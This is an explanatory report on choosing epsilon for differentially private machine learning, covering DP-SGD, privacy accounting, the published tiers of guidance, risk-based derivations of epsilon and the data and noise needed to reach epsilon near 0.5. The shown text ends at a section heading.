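# Realistic epsilon targets for differentially private machine learning, and whether epsilon near 0.5 is feasible for large models

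## What epsilon means and how private training works

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change the result of a computation. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed it in 2006 for statistical databases, and the US Census Bureau, Apple and Google have since used versions of it. In machine learning, the result is the trained model, which can reveal traces of its training data. Researchers have, for example, recovered recognisable faces from a facial recognition system. Differentially private training reduces these traces by adding random noise while the model learns. The strength of the limit is measured by epsilon (ε), with smaller values meaning stronger privacy. At ε = 0, the model would not depend on its training data at all, so it would be perfectly private but useless.

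Anyone who wants to train a model privately on hospital records or private messages has to choose a value of ε. This report asks which values are realistic for deployed models, and whether one near 0.5 is feasible for a large model. The most widely used guidance, *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues at Google, 2023), calls ε ≤ 1 strong but often infeasible for large models, and ε ≤ 10 reasonable. Judging whether 0.5 is worth pursuing, or whether 10 is still useful, requires some idea of what ε measures.

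### The definition

*Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail*, a blog post by the privacy researcher Ted, gives a simple example. A survey asks people whether they have used illegal drugs in the past week. Each respondent secretly flips a coin. On heads they tell the truth; on tails they flip again and answer yes for heads and no for tails. A drug user then answers yes 75% of the time and everyone else 25% of the time. A yes is three times as likely from a user, but it doesn't prove that the person used drugs. With many respondents, the survey can still estimate the overall rate of drug use. If 400 of 1,000 people answer yes, about 250 of those answers came from the second coin, which leaves about 150 yeses among about 500 honest answers, or 30%.

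Here ε is the natural logarithm of the factor of three, or about 1.1. If respondents told the truth only a quarter of the time and otherwise answered at random, ε would be about 0.5. At ε = 8, they would answer at random only about once in 1,500 times.

The general definition replaces the survey with any randomised procedure A. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of adjacent datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outcomes,

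P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

For machine learning, A is the whole training run and an outcome is a set of model weights. D and D′ are two versions of the training data that differ by one person's contribution (defined below). S can be any collection of models, for example all those that complete a certain sentence with Alice's phone number. The probabilities P come from the random choices made during training, with the data held fixed. The bound still holds when D and D′ are swapped, so Alice's data can raise or lower the probability that the trained model is in S by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from an additive δ.

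The guarantee is a property of the training procedure, so nobody can determine ε by inspecting a finished model's weights. Nothing done with the model afterwards weakens the guarantee, including querying it, fine-tuning it on other data or combining it with outside information.

The term δ (delta) lets the inequality miss by a small fixed amount. In the worst case, a procedure could have probability δ, for each record, of producing an output that can only occur if that record is present. An attacker who sees that output knows for certain that the record was in the data. Over n records, the expected number of people exposed this way is δn, which is why Ponomareva and colleagues repeat the standard advice to keep δ far below 1/n. With a million people, δ = 10⁻⁶ would still permit one expected exposure, and δ = 10⁻⁸ would permit 0.01. Near and Darais (2023) point out in *Guidelines for Evaluating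 Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for the US standards institute NIST, that picking one person at random and publishing their full record satisfies the definition when δ is 1/n or larger.

With the Gaussian noise used in private training, a somewhat looser bound still holds where the ε bound fails. But ε still has to be reported with its δ, because a single training run satisfies a whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs. Many researchers therefore state the guarantee in zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), whose single parameter ρ (rho) converts into any pair on the curve by the formula ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)). In an example from Near and Darais, ρ = 0.1 gives ε = 1.45 at δ = 10⁻² and ε = 4.39 at δ = 10⁻²⁰, although the protection is identical.

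### Whose data, and what counts as a change

Two datasets are adjacent if they differ by one privacy unit, which the people running the training choose. The unit can be one training example, one stretch of text, everything on one device, or everything one user ever contributed. Near and Darais argue that in many ways this choice matters more to real-world privacy than ε itself. In their example, a coffee stand sold 632 pumpkin spice lattes in October, 610 of them to one customer. If the unit is a single transaction, the guarantee covers the difference between 609 and 610 lattes, but an attacker may well be able to tell a customer who bought fewer than 30 from one who bought more than 200. If the unit is the customer, the guarantee covers any change in that person's purchases.

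Choosing what to protect is awkward for text because a corpus has no natural "record". Standard private training cuts text into fixed-length sequences and protects one sequence at a time. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that the sequence length, which engineers normally set for performance, also determines what the guarantee means, so the same ε protects substantially different amounts of someone's writing with sequences of 32 tokens (word pieces) and 128 tokens.

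Adjacency also specifies how the one unit may differ between the two datasets. Under add-or-remove adjacency, it is present in one dataset and absent from the other. Under zero-out adjacency, a blank record takes its place. Under replace-one adjacency, any other record may take its place. In a sum of numbers between −1 and 1, removing or blanking out one number changes the sum by at most 1, but replacing −1 with +1 changes it by 2. Replacements are therefore harder to hide, and a replace-one guarantee is roughly twice as strong as an add-or-remove guarantee with the same ε. For example, ε = 0.5 under add-or-remove adjacency is about as strong a guarantee as ε = 1 under replace-one adjacency.

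### What an attacker can learn

The factor e^ε is easier to understand as a limit on what an attacker can come to believe. Suppose that, before seeing the model, the attacker assigns probability p to a certain person being in the training data. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the model are at most e^ε times the odds before, so the updated probability is at most p / (p + (1 − p)e^−ε).

A 10% suspicion means odds of 1 to 9. At ε = 0.5, the odds can rise to 1.65 to 9, or about 15.5%. The table gives the same calculation for other values of ε, ignoring δ.

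| ε | Factor e^ε | A 1% suspicion can rise to | A 10% suspicion can rise to | A 50% suspicion can rise to | Largest possible rise from any starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.6% | 15.5% | 62% | 12 points |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.7% | 23% | 73% | 24 points |
| 2 | 7.39 | 6.9% | 45% | 88% | 46 points |
| 8 | 2,981 | 96.8% | 99.7% | 99.97% | 96 points |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.6% | 99.96% | 99.995% | 99 points |

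The last column uses a result from *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (Kazan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), which shows that the attacker's belief can never move by more than (e^(ε/2) − 1)/(e^(ε/2) + 1), whatever it was at the start. The attacker who gains most goes from about 44% to 56% at ε = 0.5, and from under 2% to over 98% at ε = 8.

In the table, an attacker who started out doubtful stays uncertain under the formal bound up to about ε = 2, but by ε = 8 the bound no longer rules out near-certainty. Measured by this bound alone, lowering ε from 10 to 8 therefore adds almost no protection, while lowering it from 2 to 0.5 adds a great deal.

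These are upper bounds, though, and they hold even against an attacker who, as Kazan and colleagues assume, knows every other record in the dataset and everything about the target except whether the target is in it. Few real attackers know this much, and most want something harder to get than a yes or no, such as the text of a message they have never seen. *Beyond the Worst Case* (2025) proves bounds for such cases, which depend on the attacker's chance of success before seeing the output. It supports the old intuition that moderate values of ε still protect against less-informed attackers with harder goals. How much reassurance this offers is disputed. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) argues that estimating privacy risk in a particular context is hard for any rigorous method, and that ε exposes this difficulty rather than causing it.

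Adding δ back changes the table very little. Kazan and colleagues show that an (ε, δ) guarantee does not imply that the ε bound holds with probability 1 − δ, though people often describe it that way. It implies a slightly weaker bound, ε′ = ln(δ′e^ε + δ) − ln(δ′ − δ), with a failure rate δ′ larger than δ. For ε = 0.5, δ = 10⁻⁶ and a failure rate of 1%, ε′ is 0.5002, so at least 99% of the time the top row of the table holds almost exactly.

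Differential privacy limits only what an attacker can learn because a particular person's data was included. By design, it does not prevent inferences from general findings. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, an observer will raise their estimate of every smoker's cancer risk, including smokers who never took part.

### One step of private training

The standard way to train a neural network under this definition is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Abadi, McMahan and colleagues adapted it to deep networks in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), and *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes nearly the same steps. Ordinary training repeatedly picks a batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which to adjust the weights to reduce the model's error), and takes a small step in that direction. DP-SGD adds clipping and noise to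 each step.

1. Draw a batch at random. Each of the N training examples enters with probability q, the sampling rate. For batches of about B examples, q = B/N.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example in the batch, and clip it. If its length exceeds a fixed clipping norm C, scale it down to length C; otherwise leave it alone. With C = 1, a gradient of length 4 shrinks to a quarter of its size and one of length 0.5 stays as it is.
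3. Sum the clipped gradients.
4. Add Gaussian noise to every coordinate of the sum, with standard deviation σC. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
5. Divide by B to get a noisy average gradient.
6. Update the weights by moving them a small distance against that noisy average.

Clipping limits each example's gradient to norm C, so adding or removing one example changes the sum by at most C, and noise of standard deviation σC covers a change of that size. Without clipping, no fixed amount of noise would be enough, because one unusual example could have an arbitrarily large gradient. Engineers often clip gradients in ordinary training too, to keep it stable, but they can do so after averaging. DP-SGD must clip each example's gradient separately, which makes it slower and more memory-intensive than ordinary training.

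Private training controls the influence of each example at every step. Adding noise once, to the finished weights, would be simpler, but Abadi and colleagues explain that nobody has a tight bound on how much one example can change the final weights of a deep network. The noise would therefore have to cover the worst case, and that much noise would ruin the model.

But every training step uses the data again and leaks a little more. The privacy accountant adds up this leakage over the whole run. It calculates ε from the noise multiplier σ, the sampling rate q, the number of steps and a chosen δ, and doesn't change the model. The crudest method adds up the ε of each step, which over thousands of steps gives a total too large to be useful. Abadi and colleagues introduced a much tighter method, the moments accountant. It starts from the privacy loss, the logarithm of how much likelier an outcome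 is with one example than without it. Because the noise is random, the loss is too, and losses from many steps partly cancel. The accountant therefore tracks the distribution of the total loss and calculates how often it could exceed ε. Sampling also reduces the leakage, because an example leaks nothing at a step where it isn't in the batch, and the attacker doesn't know which batches it was in.

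For a run of 10,000 steps with 1% of the data in each batch, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the best earlier method gave ε ≈ 9.34, while the moments accountant gave ε ≈ 1.26 for the same run with the same noise. Later accountants have lowered the computed ε further. Ponomareva and colleagues compare two on a million examples with batches of 5,000 and σ = 1. For a single pass over the data, the older method gives 1.2 and the newer 0.59, while for a hundred passes they give 4.95 and 4.62. Better accounting can therefore halve a small ε in short runs, but it helps much less in long ones. The leakage also builds up slowly, since a hundred times as much training multiplied the newer figure by only about eight.

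The ε computed by a privacy accountant is an upper limit, and probably a pessimistic one for many models, because the calculation assumes that the attacker sees the weights after every training step, while most developers release only the final weights. The reported ε can also be too low if the training code does not match the accountant's assumptions. Many pipelines shuffle the data and process it in order, because random sampling is inconvenient at scale, but report the ε for random sampling. Ponomareva and colleagues call this practice common though inaccurate.

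### People who contribute more than once

The ε that a privacy accountant computes applies to the unit whose gradient training clips. If that unit is one example, a person who contributed twenty examples has less protection than that ε implies. Under a general result called group privacy, an (ε, δ) guarantee for one unit implies a (kε, k·e^(kε)·δ) guarantee for someone who contributes k units. *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?* describes an imaginary hospital model that protects a single visit at ε = 7 and a patient with two visits at ε = 14.

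The growth in δ can be worse than the growth in ε. For k = 20 examples and ε = 2, Ponomareva and colleagues have to start from δ = 10⁻²⁴ to end with a usable δ of 4.7 × 10⁻⁶, and ε rises to 40. Starting from ε = 0.5 and a more typical δ of 10⁻⁶, the same formula gives a person with twenty examples ε = 10 and δ = 0.44, which is not a meaningful guarantee. Duplicates have the same effect, because a record that appears twenty times in the data counts as twenty units, even if nobody intended it.

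A developer can make the guarantee cover a whole person in two ways. One is to cap how many examples each person may contribute and account for the cap, which discards data. The other is to train on users instead of examples: sample users, compute one combined update from each user's data, clip it, and add noise scaled to the clipping limit. The accountant's ε then applies to the whole person. But a dataset has far fewer users than examples, so each clipped update is combined with fewer others and is harder to hide, which makes an ε of 0.5 per user much harder to reach than 0.5 per example.

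### Why a smaller epsilon costs quality

Lowering ε requires the outcome with a person's data to be closer to the outcome without it. In DP-SGD, this takes more noise (a larger σ), fewer steps, or a smaller sampling rate. With everything else fixed, more noise makes each update less accurate, fewer steps leave the model less trained, and a smaller sampling rate means smaller batches, over which the noise averages out less.

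The amount of noise added in step 4 does not depend on the batch size, so larger batches reduce its effect. With C = 1 and σ = 1, the noise on the average gradient has a standard deviation of 1/100 per coordinate for a batch of 100, and 1/5,000 for a batch of 5,000. Meanwhile, what the examples have in common adds up as the batch grows, just as the honest answers did in the drug survey. Larger batches also raise the sampling rate, which increases ε unless the dataset grows along with them. A developer can therefore reach a smaller ε without losing accuracy by using more people's data, more computation, or both. Pretraining on data that count as public also helps, since the private phase then has less left to learn.

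If the dataset and computing budget are fixed, a lower ε can be reached only by accepting a worse model. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore think the question should usually be how much data and computation it takes to reach a given ε at acceptable quality, rather than whether differential privacy "works" for a given model.

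## Published rules of thumb for choosing epsilon

Researchers chose small values of ε for published statistics well before anyone trained large neural networks privately. Cynthia Dwork wrote in a 2008 survey that the choice is essentially a social question, and that she tended to think of ε as 0.01, 0.1 or, in some cases, ln 2 or ln 3 (about 0.7 and 1.1). At these values, one person's data can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about 1.01, 1.1, 2 or 3. She reasoned that the tolerable factor depends on how likely the harm already is. Doubling or tripling a tiny risk may be acceptable, but a risk that is already close to unacceptable may have room for only a 1% increase. The coin-flipping drug survey has an ε of ln 3, the top of this range.

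Such values were practical because the early work released simple statistics. The usual way to publish a count privately is to add random noise with an average size of 1/ε. At ε = 0.1, the published count is off by about ten people on average, whether the dataset holds a thousand people or a million. Each further release from the same data uses up more of the privacy budget. In Near and Darais's example, ten analyses at ε = 0.1 each add up to ε = 1. A training run uses the data thousands of times. Ponomareva and colleagues write that ε is typically below 1 for database queries, and that deep learning usually relaxes this to ε ≤ 10. This means accepting a weaker guarantee, since a factor of e^ε means the same thing for a neural network as for a count.

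### The three tiers

The Google guidance sorts values of ε into three tiers and asks practitioners to aim for the lowest one they can reach.

1. Tier 1, "strong formal privacy guarantees", is ε ≤ 1. The protection follows directly from the definition. However, such values frequently cause a large drop in quality for large models, and "may be infeasible".
2. Tier 2, "reasonable privacy guarantees", is ε ≤ 10. Ponomareva and colleagues describe it as a widely used goal that nobody had yet documented, and expect it to give a reasonable level of anonymisation for many applications.
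3. Tier 3, "weak to no formal privacy guarantees", is any larger finite ε. Having some ε still helps, because later versions of the model then have a number to improve on, and because even a large ε can go along with much less memorisation. But above 10 the guarantee alone is not sufficient evidence that the data are anonymous. Developers may also need to audit the model, test it against attacks, or strip sensitive data out before training.

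These thresholds apply only if ε covers everything one user contributed, or a single example when no user contributed more than one. They also require add-or-remove or zero-out adjacency. Under replace-one adjacency, the equivalent thresholds would be roughly 2 and 20.

The first condition matters more in practice because a person's ε grows with the number of examples they contributed. A language model with ε = 8 per text sequence is in Tier 3 for anyone who wrote two of the training sequences, and a model with ε = 0.5 per sequence is outside Tier 1 for anyone who wrote more than two.

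Ponomareva and Kurakin, who co-wrote the guide, also published a shorter blog post for a general audience, *Making ML models differentially private* (2023). It states that ε ≤ 1 often greatly reduces the quality of large models and "thus may only be feasible for smaller models". The full guide says only that such values may be infeasible for large models. The blog post also lists the tiers without the conditions on unit and adjacency, although it discusses privacy units separately.

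The full guide treats data and computation as the usual constraints, although the blog post's wording alone suggests that model size is the deciding factor. "Infeasible" is therefore better understood as meaning infeasible with the datasets and computing budgets that developers usually have. Both versions use the qualifiers "frequently" and "may", and neither claims to prove that large models cannot reach ε ≤ 1.

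### Why the middle tier ends at 10

Ponomareva and colleagues defend an epsilon of 10 by pointing to what organisations had deployed, what researchers had managed to train and how well attacks had worked, rather than deriving it from a calculation. They also hope that privacy accounting will improve.

Past deployments give the rule of thumb the least support. Published statistics from the US Census Bureau, Facebook and Apple had used ε values from 2 to 16, but those were not trained models. For models trained on private data, the Google researchers knew of one launch with a public guarantee, a next-word predictor for Google's phone keyboard at ε = 8.9 per device. An organisation's willingness to approve a value of ε does not show that the value is safe for the people in the data.

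The academic results are better evidence, though of feasibility rather than safety. Networks with one or two hidden layers performed reasonably at ε between 0.1 and 10. Fine-tuning a publicly pretrained language model at ε = 6.7 reduced its performance by about 3%, while private pretraining at ε between 5 and 6.1 reduced one model's performance by 14% and another's by 34%. Nearly all of this work protects single examples or short stretches of text, whereas the tiers call for protecting whole users, so it probably understates the performance loss at Tier 2 where people contribute a lot of data. However, Ponomareva and colleagues stress that academic datasets are typically small, so larger ones would usually give better results.

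Private training makes it harder to extract or reconstruct training data even when ε is in the hundreds. According to the guide, this is because attackers who try this know less than the attacker in the formal definition and want something harder to get. But when auditors gave an attacker the knowledge that the definition assumes, the attacks succeeded almost as often as ε allows, so protecting against that attacker requires a small ε. The guide also cites studies in which ordinary regularisation, such as randomly switching off parts of the network during training, protected about as well as private training at large ε. In those cases it is hard to attribute the protection to the formal guarantee. The guide suggests that a Tier 2 value might be acceptable for a model that outsiders can only query, if the strongest known audit finds an ε ten times lower.

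Ponomareva and colleagues (2023) expected better accounting methods to give tighter guarantees when developers release only the final weights, as most do. Feldman and colleagues (2018) had already shown that, under certain conditions, hiding the intermediate weights strengthens the guarantee, especially for examples the model saw early in training. But *It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) constructs a loss function for which the final weights alone leak as much as the whole sequence of weights. This rules out a general reduction in ε for all neural networks. Any reduction has to come from special properties of the loss, so a developer cannot simply treat a computed ε of 10 as if it were lower.

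Ponomareva and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on what ε to aim for in large models. They write that complex models seem to keep acceptable quality at an ε of about 10, but that this guarantee "might seem dubious" formally, since it lets one record change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to about 22,000. The upper limit of Tier 2 therefore mainly reflects where models still perform acceptably.

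### How far other experts agree

Rules of thumb agree fairly well for ε below 1 but not above it. *We Need a Standard* (2025) reports interviews with differential privacy experts about a possible privacy label. One expert's scale almost matched the Google tiers: below 1 was high privacy, 1 to 10 was medium, and "above 10 is basically no privacy". Five experts regarded ε ≤ 4 as common or ideal. Another thought anything above 1 or 2 was too much for data with few attributes, but would accept up to 20 for data with many. The higher limit makes some sense, because an attacker who must guess many attributes at once has a harder job.

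Some critics reject the larger values. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025) points out that differential privacy makes the two datasets perfectly indistinguishable only at ε = 0, and objects that many organisations with large values advertise their data as protected without testing whether it is. The demand for testing is reasonable, and the Google guide asks for much the same in Tier 3. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) goes further and doubts whether any ε other than 0 has a clear privacy interpretation. That seems too strong, because ε caps how far an attacker's suspicion can rise, which is as clear an interpretation as most safety limits have. The paper argues more convincingly that two datasets released with the same ε will very likely differ in how vulnerable they are to a given attack.

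A rule based on precedent can also drift upwards. *A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* (2026) trains a health model across several institutions and settles on ε ≈ 13.4. It justifies this choice by describing values from 10 to 15 as the accepted "sweet spot" for this kind of training and by citing Apple's use of about 8 and the Census Bureau's use of 17.14. It also reports that the model did no better than guessing at ε < 1, which may well be true for that dataset. That failure is a reason to collect more data or choose a simpler model, but it does not make 13.4 a strong guarantee. Under the Google tiers, that value would also call for audits or other safeguards.

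The census comparison has a further problem, because the Bureau stated its guarantees in zCDP, and the widely quoted total of ε = 19.61 comes from converting them at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, instead calculate which ε would limit an attacker's success to the same degree as the Bureau's guarantees. They get about 4.25 if the attacker may wrongly flag 1% of the people who are not in the data, 2.94 at 5% and 3.18 at 10%. At the 1% rate, an ε of 4.25 means the attacker can correctly flag at most about 70% of the people who are in the data, while 19.61 taken alone would allow practically 100%.

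Under an ε threshold such as 10, a system with a tiny δ can fail while a less private one with a larger δ passes. Comparing the systems' zCDP parameters ρ, when both have them, avoids this.

### Official guidance

The US standards institute NIST has come closest to an official position. In its December 2023 draft, Near and Darais wrote that, by current consensus, a conservative setting of ε ≤ 1 gives strong real-world privacy in most cases. They considered the protection less clear for values from 1 to 20, which many deployments use. Experiments had shown that values near the upper end do not always protect people in practice, although this depended heavily on the situation. Near and Darais described how to set ε as an open question.

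NIST finalised the document in March 2025 as Special Publication 800-226. According to *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026), the final version cites a study that treats ε = 0.1 as strong and describes values below 1 as reasonable. It again places many deployments between 1 and 20 and warns that the upper end may not be meaningful. If that account is accurate, "reasonable" means values up to 1 at NIST and up to 10 in the Google guide. A company that calls its ε reasonable should state whose scale it is using.

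NIST sets no limit that a system must meet. Its guidelines help organisations judge claims, such as a vendor's promise that nobody can be re-identified from its software's output, and NIST describes the draft as a first step towards a standard that would prescribe parameter settings. The guidelines also cover data analysis in general, where ε ≤ 1 is often easy to meet. As a target for a large language model, ε ≤ 1 is much harder to meet, and NIST's range of 1 to 20 is too wide to help choose between, say, 2 and 8.

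European regulators have given even less numerical guidance. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy authorities, published draft guidelines on when data count as anonymous. One test is whether an observer would reach a significantly different belief about a person if the release had left out that person's records. Differential privacy limits that difference, but Brännvall and colleagues note that the guidelines never mention differential privacy, and say they know of no data protection authority that has set values for its parameters. No authority has ruled on whether the 12-point shift in belief that ε = 0.5 allows is significant, so a developer cannot show that even a Tier 1 model meets a legal threshold.

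### Deriving epsilon from a stated risk

A data holder can calculate ε from a limit on how much an attacker may learn, rather than start from a customary number. Suppose a hospital decides that an attacker who is 10% sure that a certain patient is in its data must never become more than 25% sure. The attacker's odds may then rise by a factor of three, from 1:9 to 1:3, so the hospital needs ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

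*Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* (Pathiraja and Reiter, 2026) extends this reasoning from presence in the data to a sensitive fact, such as whether a person has a disease. An attacker sees the published result and works out the odds that the person has the disease. The paper divides these odds when the person took part in the study by the odds when they did not. The result is the odds ratio, which measures how much privacy the person lost by taking part.

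The attacker may have an odds ratio above 1 before seeing any result, because being in a study can itself be informative. Publishing the result can then multiply that ratio by at most e^(2ε). The exponent is 2ε rather than ε because the attacker is weighing "has the disease" against "does not have it". Either possibility can differ from the person's absence by a factor of e^ε, so the two can differ from each other by the square of that factor. Replace-one adjacency is stricter for the same reason. If the data holder will tolerate a multiplication by at most B, it follows that

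ε = ½ ln B

The tolerance may depend on what the attacker believed beforehand. Pathiraja and Reiter call the full set of tolerances an odds risk profile, and the data holder uses the smallest ε that the profile produces.

Pathiraja and Reiter's example draws on a real study of Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder. About half of the 1,095 participants had the disease, compared with about 0.125% of the population the study drew on. An attacker who knows these figures would give a participant a 50% chance of having Crohn's and a non-participant 0.125%, an odds ratio of about 800 before the study publishes anything. In the illustrative profile, the agency accepts up to a fivefold increase in this ratio for such an attacker, who already knows so much, which gives ε = ½ ln 5 ≈ 0.805. A second attacker knows nothing about how common the disease is and starts at 50% either way, with an odds ratio of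 1. Here the agency accepts only a doubling, so ε = ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.347. No other attacker in the profile requires a smaller value, so the agency adopts 0.347, perhaps rounded to 0.35 or 0.30.

The formula makes it easy to see which tolerances the familiar values of ε imply.

| Largest tolerated increase in the odds | ε | A 50% suspicion can rise to |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.35 | 67% |
| 2.7 times | 0.5 | 73% |
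| 5 times | 0.80 | 83% |
| 10 times | 1.15 | 91% |
| 100 times | 2.3 | 99% |
| 1,000 times | 3.5 | 99.9% |
| 485 million times | 10 | nearly 100% |

An agency that raises the increase in odds it will tolerate from 2-fold to 1,000-fold moves ε only from 0.35 to 3.5. Nobody would choose ε = 10 by this method, because it would mean accepting a 485-million-fold increase in the odds. The risk-based method and the Google tiers give different values because the method protects against the attacker in the formal definition, while Tier 2 depends on real attackers being much weaker.

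The method assumes pure differential privacy (δ = 0), while DP-SGD gives an (ε, δ) guarantee. Pathiraja and Reiter leave the extension to other definitions for future work. The method also assumes that the attacker's beliefs about everyone else do not depend on the target, which might not hold in a small study or one that includes several members of a family. The profile is also a judgement. If the agency had accepted a fivefold increase for the second attacker too, the method would have given an ε of 0.805, more than twice as large.

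The Crohn's example also shows that ε may affect only a small part of a person's risk. An attacker who knows that someone is in the study already puts their chance of having the disease at 50%, up from 0.125%. Preventing that increase requires keeping the list of participants secret, because a smaller ε has no effect on it.

Finally, the method sets ε without accounting for whether the result will be useful. A single count from the study, released at ε = 0.347, would be off by about three people on average, which is fine. If the agency releases 100 counts and splits the budget evenly between them, each would be off by about 290, in a study of 1,095 people. More careful accounting would reduce the error, but private training has the same problem because every step uses part of the budget. A statistics office can choose ε based on risk alone and publish fewer tables, whereas a developer who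 needs thousands of training steps may be unable to train a usable model at that ε.

### Whether the number is the real difficulty

Edwige Cyffers argues in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* that the search for the right ε has been overemphasized. People are bad at judging probabilities in general, and no single number can capture whether a disclosure is harmful, because that depends on who receives the information and on what terms. Cyffers compares ε with a classifier's accuracy, which people still measure even though few users could say how accurate a medical test needs to be and experts have to work that out for each application.

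Cyffers argues that if organisations believe nobody knows how to set ε, they may turn to methods that are easier to explain but much easier to break, such as removing names. Cyffers would put the burden of proof on those methods. Cyffers also argues that the order of magnitude of ε matters far more than the exact figure, and that what the privacy budget covers matters even more.

In one example, Cyffers defends fairly large values of ε with a survey that asks for a person's favourite emoji out of 3,790 and randomizes each answer with some probability. At ε = ln 3, which gave a true answer 75% of the time in the drug survey, the reported emoji would be wrong 99.92% of the time. Getting back to 75% true answers requires ε ≈ 9.3. Even at this large value, a quarter of the answers are false, so the respondent has some deniability. Large values can therefore protect against an attacker who has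 to guess among many possibilities and starts with no idea of the answer. An attacker who has already narrowed the choice to two emojis and then sees one of them reported can be almost certain it is the true answer, since the odds between the two shift by a factor of more than 11,000.

Cyffers's more serious worry is that researchers competing for the smallest ε will find ways to lower it without improving privacy. One way is to pretrain on public data that overlap with the supposedly private data. For example, experimenters have pretrained image models on one standard dataset and then "privately" fine-tuned them on a closely related one. The ε for fine-tuning may be small, but it does not cover what the model already learned from similar or duplicate images during pretraining.

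Another way to report a small ε is to protect only the labels. A developer training a model to predict disease from health records could report a small ε for the diagnoses while using the records without any protection. If the model is accurate, the records reveal the diagnoses anyway.

Trusting more parties can also lower the reported ε. When many people's devices train a model together, each can add noise to its own update before sending it to a server. Someone who does not trust the server would compute ε from the single update it receives from a device, while someone who does can compute ε from the combined updates. Because everyone's noise adds up in the combined updates, the second ε is smaller by a factor of about √n with n participants. With 100 participants, the same training run with the same noise could be reported as ε = 5 or ε = 0.5.

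These are the first things to check for a claim of ε ≈ 0.5, and they can easily matter more than the difference between 0.5 and 1. Cyffers also identifies cases where no value of ε would help. If a company promises to protect people's clicks on adverts but trains a model to predict those clicks, an accurate model has to reveal them.

The advice to look only at the order of magnitude works for telling 0.5 from 50, but it is less convincing for machine learning. Most private models report values between about 1 and 10, the range in which the formal limit on an attacker's certainty changes most. An epsilon of 2 keeps an initially doubtful attacker uncertain, while 8 does not, yet both are single-digit values that count as "reasonable" in the Google tiers.

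## How epsilon, data, batch size and noise trade against each other

To meet a target ε, a developer has to balance the noise multiplier σ, the sampling rate q and the number of steps k. The clipping norm does not affect ε, because the noise scales with it. Model size does not affect ε either, although the noise may do far more harm to a network with a billion weights than to one with a thousand.

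In practice, developers fix ε, the batch size and the number of steps, then use a privacy accountant to find the smallest σ that meets the target. They have to choose the number of steps before training starts because every extra step raises ε.

### A formula for rough planning

Ponomareva and colleagues give a very rough formula for how the three settings combine:

ε ≈ A·q√k/σ + B·k·q²/σ²

A and B are almost constant, varying slightly with q and δ (B is not the batch size here). The second term is proportional to the square of q√k/σ. When q√k/σ is well below 1, the first term dominates, so doubling the noise halves ε and quadrupling the steps doubles it. When q√k/σ is large, the second term dominates, so doubling the noise cuts ε to a quarter.

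*TAN Without a Burn* (Sander, Stock and Sablayrolles, 2022) finds that when σ is above about 2, DP-SGD behaves almost as if it had a zCDP guarantee with ρ = k·q²/(2σ²). The standard conversion to ε then gives the constants A = √(2 ln(1/δ)), which is 4.8 at δ = 10⁻⁵ and 6.1 at δ = 10⁻⁸, and B = ½.

For a 10,000-step run with q = 1%, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the formula gives ε ≈ 1.23, close to the 1.26 from Abadi and colleagues' accountant. The formula also shows what it would take to bring that run down to ε ≈ 0.5 by changing one thing at a time.

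| Change | From | To | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| More noise | σ = 4 | σ ≈ 9.7 | 2.4 times the noise on each update |
| Smaller batches | 1% of the data | 0.41% | 2.4 times the noise on each update |
| Fewer steps | 10,000 | about 1,700 | The model trains for a sixth as long |
| More people, same batch size | N | 2.4 N | No extra noise or computation |

Only the last change leaves the model's training undisturbed, and it depends on finding the people.

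### When every step uses the whole dataset

The noise required for a small ε is easiest to calculate when every batch contains the whole dataset (q = 1). Sampling then adds no privacy, so all the protection comes from the noise.

In each step, one person can shift the sum of gradients by at most 1, measured in units of the clipping norm, and the noise has standard deviation σ. Over k steps the shifts can add up to k, while the independent noise adds up to only σ√k. An attacker therefore has to tell apart two bell curves whose centres lie μ = √k/σ standard deviations apart. The exact relation between ε and δ is

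δ = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε·Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, apply the same formula, which Balle and Wang derived in 2018, to small batches taken in a fixed order. Each person then appears in one batch per pass, so k becomes the number of passes over the data.

The table shows solutions to the formula for δ = 10⁻⁸, which are original calculations rather than published figures. The last column is for a developer who wants the average gradient to have the same noise as it would with one million people at ε = 8.

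| ε | μ | σ needed for 1,000 steps | Noise compared with ε = 8 | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 312 | 13 times | 13 million |
| 1 | 0.20 | 161 | 6.8 times | 6.8 million |
| 2 | 0.38 | 84 | 3.5 times | 3.5 million |
| 8 | 1.34 | 24 | 1 | 1 million |
| 10 | 1.62 | 19 | 0.8 times | 0.8 million |

Lowering ε from 8 to 0.5 takes about 13 times as much noise, and lowering it from 2 to 0.5 takes about 3.7 times as much. The noise on the average gradient is σ divided by the number of people, so a dataset larger by the same factor cancels the increase. An app with 100 million users may have 13 times as many people as it needs at ε = 8, but a hospital that already uses all its patient records does not.

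Cutting steps is a poor substitute. Since μ grows with √k, reducing μ 13-fold at the same noise requires about 174 times fewer steps, or 6 instead of 1,000.

Training on thirteen times as many people also takes thirteen times the computation in this regime, because every step computes a gradient for each person.

### When each step uses a small batch

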